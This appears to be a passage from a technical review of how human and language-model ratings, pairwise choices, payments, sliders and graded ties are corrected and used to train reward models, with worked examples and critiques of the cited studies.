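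There was also no independent measure of quality to show which ranking was right, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. The analysis shows that developers can identify unusual raters from data they already have, but not that corrected scores produce a better reward model, because OpenAI collected these ratings to evaluate finished systems and trained its reward model on pairwise choices.

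### STEADY: rebuilding praise and criticism

Robots that learn directly from a person's feedback have to know whether a score is praise or criticism. A 6 is praise from someone who usually gives 4s and criticism from someone who usually gives 8s. STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), the algorithm that Yu and colleagues developed after showing people the same robot clips twice, works this out from one person's scores as they arrive:

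1. It splits the first 20 scores into a positive pile (those above the average) and a negative pile (the rest).
2. It tries each new score in both piles and leaves it in the one where it makes the piles more different. The measure of difference is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance you would have to move the scores in one pile to turn it into the other.
3. It gives the score a weight that depends on its place in the pile.
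4. If the new score is within three standard deviations of the centre of both piles, the algorithm usually moves the lowest positive score to the negative pile and the highest negative score to the positive one, to reduce the overlap.

For a score $f$ in the positive pile, the weight is

$$w(f)=\begin{cases}1+S(\mu_-,\mu_+)+S(\mu_+,f) & \text{if } f \text{ is above } \mu_+\\[2pt] 1-S(\mu_-,\mu_+)+S(f,\mu_+) & \text{if } f \text{ is between } \mu_- \text{ and } \mu_+\end{cases}$$

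where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the means of the two piles and $S(a,b)$ is the share of the positive pile between $a$ and $b$. Suppose the means are 8 and 4, 45% of the positive pile lies between them, and 25% lies between 8 and 9. A 9 then counts as praise with a weight of $1+0.45+0.25=1.70$. If 15% of the pile lies between 7 and 8, a 7 gets $1-0.45+0.15=0.70$. The published formula has an odd consequence here. If 35% of the pile lies between 6 and 8, a 6 gets a weight of 0.90, more than the 7, although it is presumably weaker praise.

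STEADY forms its groups around each person's own scores, so it reduces the effects of a rater's offset and scale without needing anyone else's ratings. It fails in much the same situation as z-scoring. If the robot does well from the start and deserves nothing below an 8, STEADY still treats some of the scores as criticism.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on the button-pressing task from their rating study. They used the TAMER algorithm to train a separate model on each participant's feedback, giving 45 models with STEADY and 45 with each alternative. Each model controlled the real robot ten times. The robot received 10 points for pressing the button, with smaller rewards for moving towards it and smaller penalties for moving away.

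| Feedback used in training | STEADY's lead in average reward |
|---|---|
| Binary (good or bad) | 4.22 |
| Raw scores, minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Scores converted to good or bad at the midpoint | 4.99 |
| Scores converted to good or bad by comparison with the recent average | 6.07 |

All four differences were significant, and they are large when a successful press is worth 10. The raw scores did not beat binary feedback, so the scalar ratings were useful only after processing. But the experiment doesn't show which step of STEADY helped. The version that compared each score with the recent average did worst, so an adaptive boundary can't be enough on its own. However, Yu and colleagues did not test STEADY's piles without the weights. They also tested only one simple task and one learning algorithm.

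### Keeping less of the number

Another approach is to discard the least reliable parts of a score. Yannakakis and Martínez recommend turning ratings into ranks within each rater. A developer compares every pair of scores from the same person and records which item scored higher, but never compares scores from different people. Raters A and B then produce the same six pairs from their four answers, and a Bradley-Terry model can learn from all of them. Yannakakis and Martínez suggest considering whether to leave out pairs that a rater scored hours or more apart.

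Ranks remove a rater's offset, scale and any unevenness in the steps. They are also safer than z-scores when raters get batches of different quality. For Raters C and D, ranks don't show that D's answers were better, but they also don't imply that C's best answer beat D's worst. Ranks also discard all ties and the sizes of the differences, and the developer can't use a rating from someone who rated only one item. Order effects remain, since a contrast effect can reverse a close pair.

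Yannakakis and Martínez cite a 2014 study in which converting ratings to ranks gave more reliable results than treating them as unordered categories, on both artificial and human ratings. This comparison doesn't show that ranks work better than a regression on the scores.

R4, the method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, uses the order of the rating categories directly. Kharyal and colleagues take one clip from each of the $n$ categories, add up the reward that the model predicts over each clip, and rank the clips by these totals. The loss is the squared gap between each clip's predicted rank $\hat R$ and its human category $c$, with both counted from 0:

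$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\hat R_i-c_i\bigr)^2$$

If the human categories of three clips are 1, 2 and 0, and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1+0+1)/3=0.67$. Ordinary ranks change in jumps, which gives the training procedure no direction for improvement. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which change smoothly with the totals. For totals of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the soft ranks in Kharyal and colleagues' example are 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

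The loss doesn't depend on how much better one category is than the next, and clips in the same category can have different rewards. The loss still penalises bigger mistakes more. With five categories, swapping two neighbours gives a loss of 0.4, while swapping the best and the worst gives 6.4.

Kharyal and colleagues proved that a reward function minimizes R4's loss exactly when it ranks every clip in a higher category above every clip in a lower one. The proof assumes error-free ratings, so its guarantee doesn't extend to ratings from real people. In experiments with simulated ratings, R4 beat the older rating-based method on all three tasks with a fixed dataset, either learning faster or reaching higher final rewards. When feedback arrived during training, the robots learned significantly faster with R4 than with any of four other methods in three of six tasks, and reached higher final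 rewards in four.

In the experiments with feedback during training, the simulated rater used fine categories for poor behaviour at first and merged them as the robot improved. This imitates people whose standards change, but a program changes its standards far more consistently than a person would. A developer using R4 with pooled raters would have to draw each set of clips from one person's ratings. Otherwise, a lenient rater's third category would count as equal to a strict rater's.

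### Keeping only what three raters agree on

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the strictest filter, which discards whole judgements. Because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, it replaces scores with yes-or-no judgements. The researchers used a dataset of short comments by up to three people on each chatbot answer, and a language model turned the comments into judgements on specific principles, such as "clarity: yes". They kept a judgement only if both other raters had commented on a similar principle. This and other filters cut about 1.2 million judgements to about 100,000.

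They also trained a simpler reward model on helpfulness alone. For its training data, they kept an answer only if all three raters had called it mostly or perfectly helpful, or all three had called it slightly helpful or not helpful. The table compares the reward models on two tests that require choosing the better answer.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on pairwise choices | 78.5 | 68.9 |
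| Helpfulness, unanimous yes or no | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Many principles | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Many principles, but tested only on accuracy | 81.9 | 70.9 |

All the models were trained on the same questions and answers or a subset of them. The unanimous helpfulness labels, the closest to corrected ratings, gave only a small advantage. The 2.5-point lead on JudgeBench could be due to chance, because the test has only a few hundred items and its scores have a standard error of about two points. The model trained on many principles did better, partly because the researchers gave it the principle that suited each part of the test. Without that help, its lead over the helpfulness model shrank on RM-Bench and disappeared on JudgeBench.

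A stricter filter did not always improve the scores. Requiring principles to match more closely reduced the number of examples from 33,000 to 11,000, and the scores fell to 81.9 and 73.7. A looser match gave 95,000 examples and scores of 82.8 and 72.3.

Keeping only unanimous labels filters out most independent mistakes. If each of three raters gives the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time, all three agree on 52% of answers, and the shared verdict is right in 98% of those cases. But the filter also removes minority views. If 30% of people dislike a certain style for good reasons, three random raters will all approve of it 34% of the time and all disapprove 3% of the time, so the share of disapproval among the remaining labels falls from 30% to 7%. The filter also can't remove a bias that all three raters share.

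### Language models as raters

Developers often replace human raters with language models, which don't get tired and can score each answer in a separate call, so earlier answers don't affect the score. The models still differ in severity. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a Rasch scale fitted to people's ratings of hate speech. All nine were less severe than the median human rater.

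A severe rater on this scale is slow to call a comment hateful, so the models' low severity means they flagged comments more readily than the typical person did. Across a larger group of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe ($r=0.52$) and so to flag fewer comments.

One severity figure per model was not enough to describe the differences. All nine models were especially likely to label a comment as hate speech overall, but they were generally less likely than expected to label it as dehumanising or as a call for violence or genocide. Their thresholds also depended on the group a comment targeted. For example, every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its general severity would predict.

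Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the order of the ten questions in the prompt, which made four of the nine models significantly less likely to give hateful ratings. For GPT-OSS 120B, the most affected model, the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer fell by nearly half.

Raters can differ widely in severity even when they have similar correlations with human scores, the usual measure of quality. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli had 12 models score 977 Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below, but all 12 models' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Averaging a model's repeated scores for an essay made the result more stable but did not remove the model's bias.

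New versions of a model can also change the scale. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score shifted in all five, by 19 to 133 points. The largest shift came with the update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, which made the scores harsher. A constant offset does not harm a reward model, but a shift halfway through data collection can. If the old version scored one chatbot's answers and the new version scored its successor's, the reward model could learn to penalise the successor's style.

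Sunkavalli also tested for a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of an essay influences the separate scores for criteria such as grammar and argument. When models and two human raters scored the same essays on the same criteria, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human. An earlier comparison had suggested that models were at least as prone to the effect as trained human raters, but the two groups had scored different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether models are more prone to the effect than people. Having the models score each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the effect, from a median correlation of 0.31 to 0.16.

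A model's severity can be corrected in the same way as a person's, by comparing its scores with human scores on a shared set and subtracting the difference. With 10 human-scored essays, this reduced the models' typical error from 191 points to 167, and with 100 essays to 160. Most of the error remained because the models also disagreed with people about individual essays. Some of it may come from the human scores, whose reliability could not be checked because each essay had only one set. Re-scoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes.

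In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) examined the disagreement that remains after a Rasch correction. They fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings by 17 small language models. The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37, which rose to 0.69 when they used only the three expert raters and the seven largest language models.

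They then estimated how hard each summary was to judge on each criterion by measuring how far its ratings differed from the Rasch model's predictions. These estimates were only weakly correlated between people and language models (0.15 for the full groups). Some of the mismatch must be noise, since a handful of ratings gives only a rough measure of difficulty. But checking whether a summary was faithful to its article was much harder for the language models than for people, while judging coherence was harder for people. A developer could therefore send the factual checks to human raters, since subtracting a language model's average severity would not correct its errors on them.

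## Ratings compared with pairwise choices

The corrections described so far are meant to fix scores after raters have given them. A developer can avoid some of these corrections by asking raters which of two answers is better, but won't learn how much better it is.

### What a choice removes

Take one rater and two answers to the same question. In the model of the score, the difference between the two scores is

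$$s_1-s_2=b_r\,(q_1-q_2)+(c_1-c_2)+(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)$$

The offset $a_r$ cancels when a rater compares two answers, and a positive scale $b_r$ can't change which one the rater prefers. Unequal steps between categories don't change the choice either, because any scale that gives better answers higher numbers produces the same winner. A rater who was stricter last week still judges both of today's answers by the same standard.

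Order effects and some of the noise can remain in pairwise choices. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 and the answers differ in quality by 1, a rater with $b_r=1$ picks the better answer about 76% of the time. Some of the noise may not affect choices, because a rater who hesitates between giving an answer a 6 or a 7 can still be sure that it is better than the other one. But a rater who overlooks a factual error when scoring an answer will probably overlook it in a comparison too.

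Pairwise choices are also subject to any error that depends on a feature of the answer. If raters overvalue long answers by 1.2 points, they will rank a long answer of quality 6 above a short one of quality 7 whether they score the two or compare them. Raters who want different things from a chatbot will still disagree when they compare answers.

Scores can offer much of the same protection if one person scores both answers and the developer uses only the difference. The case for pairwise choices therefore depends on whether people judge more reliably when they compare answers, and on how useful it would be to know the strength of each preference, which choices don't record.

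### What a choice loses

Casper and colleagues illustrate the loss with two kinds of behaviour, A and B. Raters always see that A is worth 1. B is worth 10, but raters recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise think it is worth 0. B's average perceived value is therefore $0.4\times10=4$, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices puts A ahead by $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$, and collecting more choices only makes that estimate more precise. A regression on scores estimates 1 for A and 4 for B, which still undervalues B but ranks it correctly above A.

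The same scores can also mislead the regression. Suppose B is worthless, but 40% of raters fall for its confident tone and give it a 10. The regression then scores B higher, while the pairwise choices correctly favour A. Averaging lets a minority with strong opinions outweigh the majority, which helps if the minority has noticed something the others missed and hurts if it has been fooled. Discarding outlying scores, as HelpSteer2 did, also gives up some of the advantage that scores have in the original example.

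Comparing the two behaviours did not cause the loss. If raters had said how much better B was, 40% would have answered +9 and 60% −1. The average would have been +3, the same as the difference between the average scores of 4 and 1.

### Do ratings and choices agree?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings imply the same preferences as direct comparisons. They used 500 pairs of answers by Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Thirteen online workers rated the answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the two answers in each pair and could call them equal. Four workers judged each item.

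Bansal and colleagues report that the two methods disagreed in 58% of the human comparisons and 59.4% of those by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that did the same tasks. Their tables show that these figures should be the other way round, so the human figure is 59.4%. Most of it comes from ties:

| Human ratings and direct comparisons | Share |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in the ratings, winner in the comparison | 27.5% |
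| Winner in the ratings, tie in the comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

A pair with ratings of 6 and 6 counts as a mismatch if one answer was judged slightly better in the direct comparison. Outright reversals make up 14.2% of the total, but about a third of the cases in which both methods produced a winner. Ties were common in the ratings partly because about 80% of the answers scored above 4, so most fell into three categories.

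The mismatch also includes ordinary disagreement between people, because different workers did the two tasks. Bansal and colleagues measured this disagreement by checking one worker's comparisons against the combined verdict of three others. They gave half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, agreement between the ratings and pairwise choices in the table is $40.6+0.5\times45.0=63.1\%$. This is a rough check, because the two calculations may combine the workers' answers differently, but it suggests that switching between ratings and pairwise choices added little to the disagreement already present between workers.

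Bansal and colleagues think people also look for different things when they rate and when they compare. In their summary, raters favoured dense answers and people who compared answers favoured accurate ones. But in the example they discuss, people chose the denser answer when comparing and marked it down for its density when rating. A few explanations like these can't establish a general pattern. However, mismatches were more common when the answers had similar ratings. The average gap in ratings was 1.58 points when both methods picked the same winner and 1.28 when they picked opposite ones.

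### What the mismatch did to training and evaluation

Bansal and colleagues then trained a regression reward model on ratings and a Bradley-Terry reward model on choices. Both sets of labels came from GPT-3.5, because there was too little human data. The regression model could use every rating, but the Bradley-Terry model had to drop all ties. Ties made up 47.1% of the pairs, including those where GPT-3.5's verdict changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

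For each of 553 new questions, Alpaca generated 64 answers and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Half the evaluation used direct comparisons and half used ratings. A tie counted as half a point for each side.

| | Gain in win rate, by direct comparison | Gain in win rate, by ratings |
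|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Reward model trained on choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are measured against a random answer by Alpaca. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation method favours the reward model trained in the same format, but the evidence is lopsided. The rating-trained model led by only 0.7 points when judged by ratings, well within chance for 553 questions, while the choice-trained model led by 5.9 points when judged by pairwise choices, about two standard errors. It is safer to conclude that the choice-trained model did at least as well, even after losing nearly half of its data to ties, and that the ratings showed no clear difference between the two. The result is still a good reason to be suspicious when researchers train and test a method in the same format.

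### The same answers, rated and compared

The HelpSteer2 data allow a closer comparison because the same people rated both answers to a question and then said which was better. Wang and colleagues gave them six options, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, with no option for a tie. Raters could also reject both answers. Three to five people judged each pair.

In Wang and colleagues' data, ratings and choices agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two answers' helpfulness scores and the strength of the preference. The agreement may be much closer than with Alpaca partly because Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements and removed pairs on which raters still disagreed strongly. Their raters had also just scored the answers they were comparing, so they may have chosen partly to be consistent with those scores.

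The pairwise choices also needed heavy filtering. Agreement on the raw preferences (weighted kappa) was only 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues removed outliers, pairs with widely spread judgements, and the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

To use the strength of each preference, they multiplied the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss by a number $m$, which was 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

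$$L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\,\log\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

A strong preference then counts as if it had occurred three times. They compared this with an earlier "margin" version, which puts $m$ inside the function, as $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)-m)$, so that the loss becomes small only once the gap exceeds $m$. They also tried starting each Bradley-Terry model from the finished regression model instead of from the original chatbot. These are the scores on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs:

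| Loss for the choices | Started from the chatbot | Started from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Scaled, with extrapolation | not reported | 94.1 |

The regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0. Plain choices therefore added nothing to a model that had already learned from ratings, and only the scaled loss improved on it. The extrapolation in the last row takes the change in the model's weights during the second stage and extends it by about half. Wang and colleagues tried many values for the extension and kept the best, so some of the final 0.4 points may be luck. The resulting reward model topped the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. They used it to train a chatbot that scored 85.0 on Arena-Hard, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult questions, up from 55.7 for the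 original chatbot.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the training uses all the information in it. Their results fit this, since the best regression and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch differ by only 0.3 points. But the conditions favoured ratings, because each rater saw both answers together and several people rated every answer. Early attempts to turn the ratings into choices and train a Bradley-Terry model on them worked poorly. RewardBench also tests only whether a model scores the better of two answers higher, so it can't show whether the gaps between the model's scores are the right size.

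### Why order alone can't settle a trade-off

The size of each improvement matters when a developer can improve some answers only at the expense of others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two chatbots on three questions. The first avoids a dangerous medical error on one question, an improvement worth 100, while the second is better by 0.2 on each of the other two. The second chatbot wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far more valuable.

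They prove that no training method that uses only ordinal data can always pick the best available chatbot. The proof uses only two questions. Suppose a developer can build only chatbot 1, which gives better medical advice, or chatbot 2, which writes better poems. One developer cares more about the advice and another cares more about the poems, but they agree on which answer to each question is better. Their ordinal data are therefore identical, so any such method gives both of them the same chatbot, which is the wrong one for one of them.

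The theorem is correct, but it assumes that choices reveal only the order of the answers. The Bradley-Terry model also estimates the strength of a preference, from how often people choose each answer. Whitfill and Slocum reply that frequency is a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two improvements look equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, so the frequency can't be observed directly. A reward model can estimate it by pooling similar pairs, but correcting the spelling would still look as important as making the advice safe.

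The proof also doesn't show how often such trade-offs occur. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples while they tuned a chatbot with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it directly on choices without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. Some of these may be trade-offs, and others may be examples that the training didn't generalise to.

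### Asking people what an improvement is worth

To get the missing sizes, Whitfill and Slocum asked raters for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The reward model then learns the payment $w_i$ as a difference:

$$L=\sum_i\bigl(r(x_i,y_i')-r(x_i,y_i)-w_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $y_i'$ is the preferred answer. The offset cancels, as it does in a pairwise choice, but the size of the preference remains. The method is proven to always find the best available chatbot if there is enough data, the payments are accurate, and an extra dollar is always worth the same to the rater.

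Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 judgements from five raters, who included undergraduates and freelancers. The raters estimated that naming a payment made each judgement take 6 to 10% longer than a simple choice. Raters could also express values relative to a reference improvement worth 1, so some of the judgements aren't payments.

They then trained one chatbot with ordinary DPO and one with a version they call cardinal DPO, which learns the payments. In both, the implied reward of an answer is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which grows as training makes the answer more probable. On held-out pairs, the squared gap between the implied rewards and the payments was 55.92% smaller for the chatbot trained on payments.

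This number is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ordinal model's training data didn't include the payment scale. Suppose three payments are 1, 2 and 3, and the ordinal model predicts 3, 6 and 9. The predictions have exactly the right relative sizes, but their mean squared error is 18.7. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the payments to the spread that Bradley-Terry models produce, but this doesn't ensure that the trained model's own predictions have that spread. It would have been fairer to fit one scaling factor to the ordinal model's predictions before computing the error.

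They also argue that the two errors would be similar if the payments were only noise, but this is wrong too. A model trained on pure noise learns to predict the average payment, which gives a smaller squared error than predictions that vary for unrelated reasons. Part of the 55.92% could therefore appear even if the payments carried no information about the answers.

### How the payments did in training

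Three further tests compare the trained models. The first comes closest to the theorem. Raters judged two chatbots that differed on only three questions, gave a choice and a payment for each, and then said which chatbot they preferred overall. Across 401 trials, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred chatbot 90.3% of the time and ordinary DPO 83.3%. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. (They add up to more than 100% because raters sometimes liked both chatbots equally, and then either pick counted as right.)

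This is the best evidence for the method because it shows that people's payments help predict their overall preferences, although order alone was enough to predict them most of the time. The reported advantage may be inflated, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several set-ups and expanded the one that looked promising.

In the second test, an existing reward model replaced the raters. A chatbot trained on the exact differences in reward achieved about 50% more reward than one trained only on which response scored higher, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that payments would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many of them as pairwise choices. But the simulated differences contained no rating error, so the benefit with human raters would probably be smaller.

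The third test used the human payments to train a chatbot based on Mistral-7B, a small open model.

| Test | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
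| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern matches the theory, with gains on important pairs and losses on style. But both models ranked held-out pairs only slightly better than chance, and Whitfill and Slocum give no significance tests for these figures. The results also vary widely with $\beta$, the setting that controls how far the chatbot may drift. At $\beta=0.01$, cardinal DPO ranked 65.0% of pairs correctly and ordinary DPO 50.0%. At $\beta=0.25$, both ranked only 34.0% correctly, which is worse than chance. Cardinal DPO never did worse overall, but the results are too unstable to establish how large its advantage is. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two differed by at most 0.4 points.

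Only one person rated each training pair, and on a separate shared set the raters agreed only about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum put the raters on a common scale by dividing each person's payments by their standard deviation. As with z-scoring, a drawback is that if a rater's batch happened to contain more serious errors, the division would scale those errors down.

The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments did not differ much. If people overstate every payment by the same factor, the rescaling removes the error. If they overstate what they would pay for safety but not for style, the chatbot will learn to value safety more, relative to style, than people actually do.

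### Comparisons on a slider

Raters can also show the size of a difference without naming a price. In Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, people watched two videos of a robot and moved a slider towards the one they preferred. The middle meant no preference, and each end meant a strong one. The model of an error-free answer is

$$\psi=\frac{r(P)-r(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta},\qquad -1\le\psi\le1$$

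where $P$ and $Q$ are the two movements and $\delta$ is the largest difference in reward between any two movements. Larger differences than $\alpha\delta$ put the slider at the end. The parameter $\alpha$ varies from person to person, and the algorithm estimates it along with the reward, so it can allow for people who push the slider further than others.

Suppose the reward depends on two unknown weights, for speed and for height. A choice shows only that the weights lie on one side of a line. If the answers are error-free and $\alpha\delta$ is known, a slider position between the ends shows which line they lie on. In simulated driving with ten features, the learned weights had a similarity of 0.86 to the true ones after 20 slider answers, where 1 is a perfect match. With three-option choices (first, second or about equal), the similarity was 0.77.

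The slider helped less with real people than in simulation. In two studies with 18 and 14 participants, a robot learned how each person wanted it to serve a drink, from ten slider answers and ten choices. The slider data predicted further answers significantly better, but the main test also used slider answers, which again favored the slider. Participants' ratings of the robot's final movement did not differ significantly between the two methods. Participants found the choices slightly but significantly easier, and did not find the slider more expressive. Their answers also seem to have been much noisier than the simulated ones, since Wilde and colleagues set the noise to 0.35 for real people, based on pilot trials, and to 0.1 for simulated ones.

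### Graded choices and ties

Many developers already collect a rough version of this information. Meta's raters for Llama 3 graded each preference on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Meta then treated the top two levels as the same and discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues propose keeping every label as a number $Z$ between 0 and 1:

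$$L=-Z\log\sigma(\Delta r)-(1-Z)\log\sigma(-\Delta r)$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the first answer's reward minus the second's. $Z$ is 1 when the first answer clearly wins, 0 when it clearly loses, and 0.5 for a tie, which moves the two rewards closer together.

Suppose the average label equals the share of people who prefer the first answer, and that share is 80%. Forced choices give a label of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so their variance is 0.16. If people can also call a tie, they might give a 1 with probability 0.6 and a 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance is only 0.06, so a reward model needs fewer labels to learn the average.

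Liu and colleagues tested this by training two small models on labels from an existing reward model. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, the number of levels made almost no difference, and all results fell between 93% and 94%.

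In a second experiment, they kept the amount of data fixed and varied the share of ties. They conclude that some ties help, but the effect on RewardBench was inconsistent. Llama scored 76.6% with no ties, 75.5% when half the pairs were ties and 77.5% when three quarters were. Gemma scored highest when a quarter were ties. Training clearly failed only when every pair was a tie, because a model can fit such data by giving every answer the same reward. The experiment replaced clear preferences with ties, which is a harder test than keeping ties that a developer would otherwise throw away.

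The simulated labels satisfied the assumption by design, but human labels may not. When people call an answer "slightly better", they probably mean that the improvement is small, not that a quarter of the population would disagree. In the spelling mistake example, everyone prefers the corrected answer, so $Z$ should be 1, but a sensible rater would call it slightly better. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. The labels would then fit the formula, but they would be predictions of popularity and would again lose the information about importance that Whitfill and Slocum want.

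### How many categories a rater can use

A developer who wants absolute ratings can also use only a few categories. White and colleagues, who developed the older of the two robot rating methods described earlier, tested how many categories work best. One of the researchers rated clips of a simulated running robot using between two and eight categories, and trained three robots with each number of categories. Three to seven categories worked better than two or eight. The researchers suggest that people can attach a clear meaning to a few categories, such as "bad" or "very good", but not to many. The result is consistent with the tone experiments, in which listeners could tell apart a handful of levels, but it comes from one expert on one task.

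Simulations by White and colleagues suggest that adding rating categories can hurt learning for reasons other than human confusion. More categories helped a simulated walking robot, which learned better from five or six categories than from pairwise choices. A simulated four-legged robot learned better from two or three categories than from pairwise choices, but it did worse as the number grew, even though the ratings contained no mistakes. The team suspects that the evenly spaced boundaries between categories didn't suit the task.

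### Do scores demand more effort?

White and colleagues also had 20 non-experts train robots for 30 minutes with ratings and 30 minutes with choices, in random order. The robots learned about as well from ratings as from choices, or better. People gave about 14.0 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 choices, and described choosing as more demanding and discouraging than rating. This contradicts Casper and colleagues' claim that scoring takes more mental effort.

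But the ratings in this study had only two categories, good and bad, so raters didn't have to make fine distinctions, such as between a 6 and a 7. Each choice took longer than a rating but covered two clips, so people got through about 17 clips a minute when choosing and 14 when rating.

The same distinction matters for text. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, by Popp, Keck and colleagues, people took an average of 26 minutes to rate eight texts on a five-point scale and 61 minutes to compare them in all 28 possible pairs. That is 3.3 minutes per rated text and 2.2 minutes per pair, with ten questions on each. These times are rough because only five people used each method. Three of the five who made comparisons found them tedious. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of texts (20 texts make 190 pairs), but a developer who trains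 a reward model doesn't need them all.

Fine scales don't seem to take much longer to use than coarse ones. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people scored robot clips from 0 to 10 almost as fast as others labelled them good or bad. That study had no pairwise choices, so it didn't test whether scoring takes longer than comparing. The slider study did test a fine scale against choices, and people found the choices slightly easier. None of these studies measured how tired raters get over a full working day, when a small difference in effort per judgement could add up.

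Reading long chatbot answers probably takes most of a rater's time, whichever question follows. After reading two answers to choose between them, a rater can also say how strongly they prefer one with little extra work, as the 6 to 10% estimate for payments suggests. But a rater who has read only one answer must read another before making a choice.
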